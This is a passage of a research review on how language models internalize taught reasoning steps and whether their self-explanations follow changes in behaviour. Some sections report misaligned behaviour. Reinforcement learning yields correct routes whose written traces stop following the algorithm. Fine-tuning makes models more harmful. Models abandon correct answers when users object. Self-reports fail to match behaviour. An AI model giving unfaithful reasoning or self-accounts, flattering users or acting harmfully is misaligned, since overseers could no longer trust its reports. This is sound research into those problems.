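| Without either product | 12 × 34 = (408) = 408 |
| No steps | 12 × 34 = 408 |

In the actual training, the program removes a fixed number of tokens at each stage, so it may remove only part of a number. The examples also give every number backwards, with 408 as 804, so that the model writes the units digit first, as a pupil does.

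Once the intermediate product 48 is no longer written out, the model still needs that number to get 408. Training therefore favours weights that produce it within the network's activations. According to *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, written steps normally guide the model towards a way of solving the problem during training, and afterwards hold results that it needs later. Internalization keeps the guidance, but the model can no longer store results in written steps.

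*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an earlier version of the idea, trained one network to predict the activations of another that wrote out its steps. It compared the result to people who go straight to a conclusion once they have thoroughly internalized a concept. The comparison is loose, because people usually drop steps themselves to save effort, whereas here the researchers delete the steps and the model has to answer without them.

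Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a similar procedure works for a problem called parity. The model sees a string of 0s and 1s and has to decide whether the number of 1s in k particular places is odd. With written steps, the number of examples a model needs to learn this grows polynomially with the length of the string, rather than exponentially. The proof shows that a model can keep this advantage after losing the steps. The schedule removes steps in chunks of geometrically changing size, so it needs only log₂ k stages, or 10 when k is 1,024, whereas removing one step at a time would take a number of stages proportional to k. Although the proof covers only parity, it gives exact mathematical reasons why internalization can work.

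### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Bai and colleagues trained a very small network from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. It had two layers, whereas Llama 3 8B has 32. After training had removed its written steps, the network answered all 1,000 test problems correctly without them. A network of the same design, trained on the same problems with only their answers, got about 1% right or less, and training it for much longer didn't help.

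A 12-layer network trained only on answers did no better. Bai and colleagues conclude that making the model larger doesn't solve the problem. But they also cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95% after fine-tuning, so size may matter more than their comparison suggests.

The network trained on answers alone still got about 81% of individual digits right. It soon learned the two digits at the right-hand end and the one at the left-hand end, and later a third from the right, but never the four in the middle. These are harder because they depend on so many digits of the original numbers. To see why, call the digits of the two numbers a₀, a₁ and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on, counting from the right. For column k of the answer:

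- sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k
- column total = sₖ + the carry from the previous column

The last digit of the column total is the answer digit, and whatever remains is the next carry. In 12 × 34, this gives:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Column total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
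| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With four-digit numbers, the thousands column adds four products, and its carry depends on six more.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned which digits of a problem affect each digit of the answer. They changed one digit of a problem and measured how much the scores for each answer digit changed. In the internalized model, each answer digit responded to the digits it should depend on, but in the model trained only on answers, many of these dependencies were missing for the middle digits. Probes also recovered the column totals much more accurately from the internalized model.

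### Storing and fetching pairs of digits

A layer of a transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer in this network has four attention heads, which can attend to different tokens. In the first layer, each head typically attends to only two digits, one from each number, and stores a combination of them at the current token. To produce an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the tokens where the first layer stored the relevant combinations.

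In 8,331 × 5,015, the hundreds column needs 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The 1 carried from the tens column makes 19, so the answer digit is 9. The network keeps the pair 3 and 5 at the token for the units digit of 5,015, and the other two pairs at the token for its hundreds digit. It keeps the pairs for the tens column at the first answer digit it has written. It seems to use these places as storage, much as a person might use the margins of a page.

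Bai and colleagues describe the stored information as partial products, but the output of a head is closer to a record of which digits it saw. If Aᵢ and Bⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the two digits, and the head gives a share α of its attention to the first, its output is roughly:

αAᵢ + (1 − α)Bⱼ

Storing the pair keeps 2 and 6 distinct from 3 and 4, although both pairs have the product 12. Another part of the network presumably turns the pair into a contribution to the column total. The researchers inferred this arrangement mainly from the heads' attention patterns, averaged over 1,000 problems. Altering a stored pair and checking whether the answer changes would be a stronger test.

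Bai and colleagues found that the network also represents digits in a way nobody taught it. It uses a Fourier representation, which describes a quantity by waves that repeat at different intervals. This resembles the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in larger models. As a digit goes from 0 to 9, its position goes once around one circle and twice around another, while another value alternates between even and odd digits. In the final layer, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits another, with each digit opposite the one that differs from it by 5.

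A formula with these waves fits the final layer almost perfectly (R² = 0.99) and the network's initial representation of the digits less well (0.84). The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because the formula has six adjustable parameters for ten digits and would reach about 0.56 on average with random numbers. The final layer of the model trained only on answers showed no obvious pattern of this kind.

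### How much of the taught method is left?

In its written steps, the model multiplied row by row. For 8,331 × 5,015, the first row is 41,655, the second is 83,310, and the running sum after them is 124,965. Without those steps, the network seems to work by columns, whose totals for the units, tens and hundreds are 5, 16 and 19. It still uses the single-digit products, sums and carries of the taught method, but it seems to group them differently, and it represents digits on circles.

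Bai and colleagues use "running sum" both for the sum of the rows, which they taught, and for the column total, which they found in the network. They didn't look for row products such as 41,655, so the network may compute those too.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether the column arrangement came from the written steps. They trained a new network on answers alone, without any written steps, but added a second training goal of predicting the column total at each answer digit. It reached 99% accuracy and developed a similar pattern of attention, along with one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once. The arrangement may simply be a convenient way for a small transformer to multiply, in which case the written steps helped the first network learn it but were not its source.

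If the internalized model no longer computes the rows, its method has changed. To establish this, researchers would have to look for the row products both in the finished network and in the version that still wrote out every step, because that earlier version may already have been combining digits by columns while it wrote the rows. Bai and colleagues analysed only the finished network.

It would also be useful to know whether the finished model could still write out the steps. Rickard's participants could go back to the taught calculation when they met a new problem, though they made more mistakes. The model may be unable to do this, because its last training examples contained no steps and further training can overwrite what a network learned earlier.

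### A model that keeps writing the steps

In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) followed a model throughout its training on GASING, an Indonesian school method that works from left to right. To add 47 and 38, a pupil first adds the tens digits, 4 and 3, to get 7, then adds the units digits, 7 and 8, to get 15. The pupil writes the 5 and adds the 1 to the tens digit, which gives 85. The method suits a language model that writes numbers from left to right, because the model can correct an earlier digit in its working before giving the final answer.

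The model had 86 million weights and learned from 90,000 worked examples in Indonesian, covering all four arithmetic operations on numbers of up to three digits. At several points in training, Lumbantobing and Situngkir blocked it from looking back at either a step it needed or an irrelevant one. Blocking the needed step did more harm, even when the model was still getting most answers wrong. It had already learned how the steps depended on one another but was making mistakes in the small calculations within them.

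Accuracy then rose from under 10% to about 60%, and eventually passed 80%. As it rose, probes could increasingly read the correct digit from the network just before the model wrote it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to mental arithmetic, in which a person knows the result of a small sum without working it out.

This doesn't amount to drift, because the model was still writing the steps and using them. A pupil who learns that 7 and 8 make 15 is still following the GASING method. We would also expect the same probe result from any model that was getting better at choosing the right digit, so the probe can't show whether the model had started remembering these results or was calculating them more accurately.

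### Writing fewer steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models to use fewer written steps rather than none. They took the idea from studies of human experts, and one of their tasks followed the algebra-like puzzles that Blessing and Anderson had given to people. Liu and colleagues point out that a model has no deadline or fatigue to make it skip steps, so they had to build that pressure into the training.

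Researchers fine-tuned a model on full solutions that began with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps", and then asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps. They kept the short solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full ones, and trained a new model on the mixture. After five rounds of this, they trained a final model without telling it how many steps to use.

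In the algebra task, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at first got only 8% of its answers right when it had to use one step fewer. These few successes were enough to start the process. By the end, its solutions averaged 2.43 steps, down from 3.19, and it still got 99.8% of the problems right. It also did slightly better on longer problems than a model trained only on full solutions (90.7% correct versus 85.9%).

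Addition was harder to shorten. The model learned to skip steps only after the researchers gave it examples with steps already missing. The average solution for numbers of up to three digits then fell from 2.86 steps to 1.46, because the model added several digits at once instead of one column at a time. Accuracy on sums that included one longer number rose from almost zero to 14%, so the model could sometimes use its larger steps on longer problems than it had practised.

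Outwardly, this resembles the merging of rules in Anderson's theory. But Liu and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so their results don't show whether a model that adds 47 and 38 in one step still carries a 1 internally.

### Searching less than the taught algorithm

A model can also learn to shorten its own searches. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, taught models to imitate A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. In a maze, A* keeps a list of places it could explore next and gives each one a score:

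score = moves from the start + estimated moves to the goal

A* gives a place five moves from the start and an estimated seven from the goal a score of 12. It always explores the place with the lowest score next. With a suitable way of estimating distance, it always finds a shortest route if one exists.

The researchers recorded every place A* added to its list and every place it explored. They trained models from scratch to write this record, called a trace, followed by the route. Their hardest task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make it unsolvable.

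Once a model could imitate the A* search algorithm, it wrote 32 solutions to each training puzzle. The researchers kept the shortest trace that led to a best possible solution, if it was shorter than the original, and fine-tuned the model on these traces. After three rounds, the model found a best possible solution to 93.7% of 200 new puzzles, up from 90.8%. On the puzzles it solved optimally, its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

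Lehnert and colleagues conclude that the model no longer imitates A* and has discovered a new way to plan. Their results also allow another explanation. A* often has to choose between places with equal scores, and the version they used chose at random, so some of its searches were short by luck. A model that learned to make the lucky choices would search less while still obeying every rule of the algorithm, so it would be using the taught method skilfully rather than departing from it. But the model might instead be skipping places that the rules require it to explore. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the individual steps of a trace, because its length is not enough.

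### Correct routes with invalid traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, wrote a program that checks the traces of models trained on mazes by carrying out each step. It rejects a trace if, for example, the model explores a wall, jumps to a square that isn't next to the last one, or gives a final route that doesn't follow from the search.

They trained models with about 380 million weights on 500,000 mazes each. One model found a valid route through 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of these routes had a valid trace. Another, trained on mazes generated by Lehnert and colleagues' method, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct routes had a valid trace. A correct route therefore did not guarantee that the model's written trace followed the algorithm. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same mismatch in Lehnert and colleagues' original model.

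The standard is strict, since one mistake invalidates a trace that may run to thousands of tokens. An invalid trace could be almost entirely correct. But another experiment shows that traces can help even when they have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the training traces so that each maze came with the search for a different maze, while the routes stayed correct:

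| Training | First type of maze | Second type of maze |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Each figure is the share of new mazes of the training type that the model solved. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. Yet a model trained on routes alone solved only 10% of the first type, so writing a trace helped a great deal even when the trace was irrelevant. This may be because writing any long stretch of text gives the network more opportunity to calculate before it produces a route.

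The models trained on correct traces may still have used what they wrote. A network may use its traces when they are informative and find another method when they aren't. Mixing in a small share of shuffled traces made a model less accurate, and accuracy recovered only when the share was large. That would make sense if the model relied on the traces at first.

The clearest sign of drift in these experiments came when Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct routes without checking the traces. The model trained on the second type of maze went from solving 56.2% of mazes to solving 89.1%, while the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

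Newly solved mazes with invalid traces could explain some of this fall, but they would not have lowered the share of all mazes that the model solved with a valid trace. That share fell from about 46% (0.562 × 0.811) to about 39% (0.891 × 0.434), so the model also seems to have stopped following the algorithm on some mazes where it used to do so. This is a change of method if only the route matters, but a rule violation if the instruction is to carry out A*. The training had no way of penalising that violation. Experienced drivers may stop checking their mirrors for a similar reason.

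Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The model trained on the first type of maze also improved, from 79.9% to 89.6%, but its traces remained as valid as before. Valmeekam and colleagues don't establish why the two models differed. The model whose traces stayed valid had started with far more valid ones, so it may have produced fewer invalid traces that could be rewarded.

### Written carries at three stages of training

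These models were small, and most learned a single task. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, a general-purpose model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. After learning from ordinary text, the model learned to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers, and finally to solve problems through reinforcement learning. Dalton tested the model after each of the last three stages on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

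Probes could identify carries about equally well after the imitation and final stages, though not very accurately in either case. At the end of the question, they identified the carry into a column correctly 71% and 74% of the time, respectively, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written steps, they did little or no better than guessing. Dalton didn't probe the middle stage.

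To test whether the model used this information, Dalton tried to switch a carry on or off inside the network, using problems in which this should change only one digit of the answer. Pushing the activations in the direction found by the probe had no reliable effect. A more flexible method, which learned which part of the activations to swap between two problems, gave the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases at the imitation stage and 12.5% at the final stage. Copying the activations of eight tokens from one problem to another never gave the predicted answer.

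The model may use carries despite these failures, because the network may spread the carry information over more tokens or layers than Dalton changed. So nobody has identified the procedure at either stage well enough to say whether it changed.

The written steps changed more noticeably. Dalton compared the model's accuracy when it gave only an answer and when it wrote out its steps:

| Latest stage of training | Answer only | With written steps |
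|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preferring better answers | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the gain at the final stage was statistically reliable. The rows also cover different problems, because Dalton left out unfinished responses, which were more common at later stages. On the 290 problems that both the first and last versions finished, written steps improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for the first version and 6.2 for the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

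Dalton got clearer results by having each version read steps written by another and then give the answer. Steps from the final version led to more correct answers whichever version read them. In one set of 100 sums, the imitation-stage model got 89% right with its own steps and 96% with the final version's. The final model got 95% right with its own steps and 91% with those from the imitation stage. The two versions scored similarly when they read the same steps, so the improvement came mainly from what the final version wrote. But both versions got 98% or 99% of these sums right without any steps, so the steps did not help on easy problems.

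The model used the steps it wrote. Dalton found ten sums that both versions could answer correctly without steps, but for which the imitation-stage model had written faulty steps. When given those faulty steps, the imitation-stage model got all ten sums wrong and the final model got seven wrong. In another test, Dalton stopped the final model from looking back at the statement that worked out a carry and the statement that used it. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 54%. Blocking two random statements instead lowered it to 79%. The imitation-stage model showed a similar pattern, but the sample was too small to show whether the two versions differed.

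Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made Olmo 3's written steps more useful, which is almost the reverse of internalization. The model may have made fewer slips or set out its working more clearly while still adding the same way internally. The stages also used different training data, so the improvement may not be due to reinforcement learning. Evidence of a new internal algorithm would have to come from inside the network, for example if editing certain activations reliably controlled carries at one stage but not at another.

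## Do a model's explanations change when its behaviour changes?

Researchers who train a model to stop writing out its steps examine its answers and activations, but they haven't asked such a model to explain how it calculates. It might still describe the method it first learned, as the children did for a few problems after they found the cancelling shortcut. Or its explanation might change along with its method, since both depend on the same weights.

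So far, researchers have tested this mostly with explanations simpler than a list of steps. They ask a model what it tends to do, or whether a particular part of the prompt affected its answer.

### Models without training in explanation

Some models can describe a behaviour they have just learned. *Tell Me About Yourself* reports that models fine-tuned on risk-seeking choices could afterwards describe themselves as risk-seeking, although none of the training examples stated that policy. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a network, a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, can produce this kind of self-description. A LoRA adapter is a set of extra weights added to fine-tune a model, and its size depends on its rank, which can be no lower than 1.

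Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, changed a behaviour and then changed it back. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which is known to make models more harmful in general. They then fine-tuned the same models on the right answers. At each stage, they scored the models' harmfulness and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful. The averages, from 0 to 1, were:

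| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour, except in the two smaller models after the second round of training, when the self-ratings dropped but harmfulness remained high.

A model that has learned to answer trivia wrongly might rate itself as harmful because that is the wrong answer for a harmless model, not because it is describing itself. Vaugrante and colleagues also produced harmful models by training on insecure computer code, which doesn't teach wrong answers to questions. Those models also rated themselves as more harmful, but the effect was smaller (0.36).

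In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found much less self-knowledge. They measured, for example, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and asked the model to predict this rate for different school subjects. Across nine sets of tests, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but their predictions were just as accurate when they were asked about AI agents in general (0.28). They concluded that the models were mostly describing a typical AI assistant. Such a description would not change when a particular model's behaviour changed.

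These findings are compatible, because Vaugrante and colleagues studied a large change in one overall trait, whereas Blandfort and Pawar studied finer differences between situations. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also describes untrained self-reports as unreliable, and trains an adapter that makes fine-tuned models report what they have learned.

### Training a model to explain itself

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes three kinds of explanation that models can learn to give:

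- what sort of text activates a particular feature in the network
- how the output would change if researchers replaced certain activations
- how the output would change if they removed part of the prompt

Researchers can find the answers by experiment and use them as training examples. In one test, they trained Qwen3-8B to explain itself and trained Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B. These are the shares of explanations that were exactly right:

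| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen3-8B was better than Llama-3.1-8B at explaining Qwen3-8B. The researchers took this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

The explanations described Qwen3-8B as it was before this training. But the training changed the weights, so the explanations no longer quite described the model giving them.

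### Explaining the old model or the new one

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked in *Introspective Coupling* which of the two models such explanations fit better. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the earlier study.

In their main task, Hint-MMLU, a multiple-choice question comes with a line such as "Hint: A". Suppose that the original Qwen3-8B answers A with the hint and B without it. A training example then asks how the answer would change without the hint, and gives the correct reply, that it would change to B. By the end of training, the model's behaviour has shifted, and it answers B either way:

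| Model | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | The answer changes to B |
| After training | B | B | The answer stays B |

The trained model's explanation will be that the answer changes to B if the model merely repeats what it learned, or that the answer stays B if its explanation has changed with its behaviour. Guo and colleagues measured the share of explanations that fit the original model's behaviour (the Orig score) and the share that fit the trained model's current behaviour (the Self score). They call it introspective coupling when Self is higher than Orig.

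Training reduced this quantity:

loss = average of −log p(e | q) + λ × average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first part rewards the model for giving a high probability to the explanation e when asked the question q. All these explanations come from the original model's behaviour. The second part, the behavioural regularizer, penalises the model for changing its ordinary answers. It uses the KL divergence to compare the probabilities that the original model (p₀) and the current model (p) give to each answer y to a prompt x. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if the original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the current model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

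Even with λ at 1, the model's behaviour drifted somewhat. On about a fifth of the questions, at least one of its two answers was different from before. Guo and colleagues then looked at the cases where the original and current models needed different explanations:

| Task | Part of the prompt in question | Explanation fits current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | A suggested answer | 79% |
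| AITA (judging whether someone in a Reddit story behaved badly) | An instruction presenting the story as a Reddit post | 82% |
| Refusal (deciding whether to comply with a request) | A description of the user's role | 63% |

The model usually described its changed behaviour correctly, although it had never been given an explanation of that behaviour. Across all Hint-MMLU questions, its Self score was about 88% and its Orig score was 78.5%. Before any explanation training, the model scored 14% to 18% on the three tasks, even with examples in the prompt.

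The result for refusals may be weaker because the model had a harder task, predicting whether a freely written reply would count as a refusal. Removing the description of the user's role also rarely turned compliance into refusal, so the model never learned to predict that change.

Without the regularizer, the result reversed. The model's answers changed much more, and its explanations fitted the original behaviour better than the current one. This is the clearest case in these experiments of explanations lagging behind behaviour. However, the training rewarded the old explanations throughout, so it doesn't show what would happen without that reward.

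### Was the new behaviour just easier to explain?

The Self score could have been higher only because the model's new behaviour was more predictable. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on correct explanations of the new behaviour. The copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, which was no better than the first model's score on the original behaviour and worse than its 88% on its own new behaviour. The copy's behaviour also drifted during this training, and its explanations again fitted its current behaviour best.

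The effect also appeared in four other models, including the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Guo and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to explain its answers using the same internal calculations that produced them. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one but not the other. They copied activations from one question to the other, at one layer and token at a time, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation:

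effect = (score after copying − score for the receiving question) / (score for the source question − score for the receiving question)

An effect of 0 means copying changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the output for the source question. In the regularized model, copying usually had a large effect on the explanation in the places where it had a large effect on the answer (r = 0.89). The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the regularizer and about 0.20 in the original model.

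This supports a shared calculation, but only for part of what the model has to explain. The model also has to say what it would answer *without* the hint. When Guo and colleagues compared explanations with those answers, the effects were smaller and the correlation appeared in only one direction of copying. They have no explanation for the difference.

### Why the regularizer might matter

Predicting its own answer helps a model match the training explanations only while its behaviour resembles the behaviour they describe. If its behaviour drifts too far, a correct self-description will often be marked as a mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore proposed that coupling depends on how well the training explanations agree with the model's behaviour during training.

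They tested this by rewriting the explanations at every step so that a chosen share fitted the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct, but at 60% or below the explanations fitted neither the original nor the current behaviour well. In these runs, the model's behaviour matched the original only about half the time, whatever the share of correct explanations. Staying close to the original model therefore seems to matter less for coupling than whether the rewritten explanations fit current behaviour.

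The 70% threshold doesn't hold generally. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour. The correct explanations for the two original models agreed on only 53% of questions, and Qwen3-8B's behaviour didn't move towards Llama's. Qwen3-8B still described its own current behaviour better than it described Llama's, although its Self score fell from 88% to 69%. The experiment that produced the threshold used a learning rate five times higher than usual, so each training step changed the weights more. Guo and colleagues had raised the rate because wrong explanations did little damage at the normal one.

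The learning rate also produced the main evidence against their hypothesis. At higher rates, the model's behaviour moved further from the original, so the training explanations fitted it less well. Under their hypothesis, coupling should have weakened, but the gap between Self and Orig widened. Both scores fell, but Orig fell faster, so the wider gap didn't mean the model was explaining itself more accurately.

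When Guo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, behaviour drifted at every rank they tried, but coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above. They acknowledge that agreement with the training explanations can't fully account for the results.

### When other training changes the behaviour

In these experiments, the behaviour changed as a side effect of explanation training. Developers more often change behaviour deliberately, by training a model on something other than explanations. Guo and colleagues tested this case by teaching the model answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". At the same time, they trained it to explain its answers to ordinary Hint-MMLU questions, but showed it no explanations for the nonsense ones.

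The model nevertheless explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had practised and 79.8% of new ones. A model with the same explanation training but no practice on nonsense questions predicted this behaviour no better than chance. The first model's explanations must therefore have drawn on what it learned from that practice.

Guo and colleagues also mixed explanation training with more ordinary material, including real chatbot conversations, warm, sympathetic replies, and blunt refusals. In all four combinations they tried, the model's behaviour shifted and its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old. They suggest developers could use such explanations to notice unintended effects of training.

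In each case, explanation training continued while the behaviour changed. A developer who fine-tunes a model a month after explanation training ends would need to know whether its explanations still change to match its new behaviour, which these experiments don't test.

### Do explanations of more varied behaviour follow too?

Hints and user roles are unusually simple influences. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour in real chatbot conversations. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names evidently caused it.

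Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of questions about whether an edit like this would change their behaviour. The models improved on new conversations and on questions about hints, which were not part of the training.

But Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as that model could predict its own. This conflicts with the 2025 results, which came from nearly the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it needs more examples to show up in such varied material. They also tried a behavioural regularizer, which kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't improve its predictions.

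Self and Orig scores weren't compared, so coupling might still have occurred. But if a model predicts its behaviour only from what it has learned about that behaviour, as an outsider would, its predictions could go out of date once the behaviour changes.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models to predict their own tendency to agree with statements, and found that the training also changed that tendency. They concluded that Llama-3.3-70B, which changed most, partly described the model it used to be. Their figures don't clearly support this. If the labels on their results mean what they seem to, Llama's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with its old behaviour. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 0.85 and 0.95, so its predictions fitted the old behaviour better.

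They also found that learning to predict single replies didn't help models describe their general tendencies. After such training, Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted properties of its reply to a particular prompt 73.6% of the time, up from 45.8%. But the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A model might therefore learn to explain particular answers accurately while its general account of a task stays the same.

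### What a test of a textbook method would need

The explanations in these experiments identify which parts of a prompt affect an answer, but they don't describe the steps that lead to it. That difference matters when asking whether a model still uses the method it was taught. Suppose a model adds 36 and 59, and someone asks what the answer would be if the second number were 56. The correct reply is 92, whether the model carries a 1 or combines a rough estimate with a last digit. If training replaced one method with the other, the explanation would still be correct, but it wouldn't reflect the change.

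This applies to any method change that leaves every answer the same. Explanations of this kind can reveal a change only if it alters how the answer depends on the question, as some shortcuts do. In Haider and Frensch's letter task, people stopped checking part of each string, so errors in that part no longer affected their answers. A model that had learned the same shortcut could truthfully report that changing those letters would make no difference. Introspective coupling might therefore extend to shortcuts that skip part of a task, though nobody seems to have tested this.

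We might also expect answers to be easier to explain than steps, because a model can work out what it would answer without a hint by redoing the question and ignoring the hint. Its explanation then follows its current behaviour automatically. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly argues that models in an earlier experiment could predict their own replies by simulating themselves, without forming any representation of how they reached those replies. A model that repeats an addition gets the same total again, but no description of how it got there.

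Plunkett, Reddy and Morris came closer to studying explanations of a method in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned models to give particular weights to different features when making choices. A model might learn to count price twice as heavily as size when choosing a flat. The models could report the weights they had learned, and further training made their reports more accurate, including for decisions they hadn't learned through fine-tuning. But a set of weights has no order of steps, and the models didn't start with one taught method and then move to another.

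To test a textbook procedure such as column addition, researchers would first have to teach it to a model and confirm that the model's totals depended on the carries. They would then keep training the model until it got correct totals without using the carries, and save versions from before and after the change.

Researchers would need to ask both versions about the general method and about particular sums. The most informative questions would be about intermediate results, such as whether a total would have been different if the units column had not produced a carry. The carry can't be removed from the prompt without changing the sum, so the researchers would have to find the correct answers by changing activations in each version. The 2025 work on self-explanation suggests this is feasible, because Qwen3-8B learned to predict the effects of such changes fairly well.

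The explanation training would have to end before the method changed, and a second model would have to receive none. Otherwise, a success would show only that a model can keep its explanations up to date while it is being trained to explain. If the later version still described the carry as necessary after its total had stopped depending on it, its explanation would not have changed with its method. If it described the carry as unnecessary but still gave column addition when someone asked how to add, only its explanations of particular answers would have changed.
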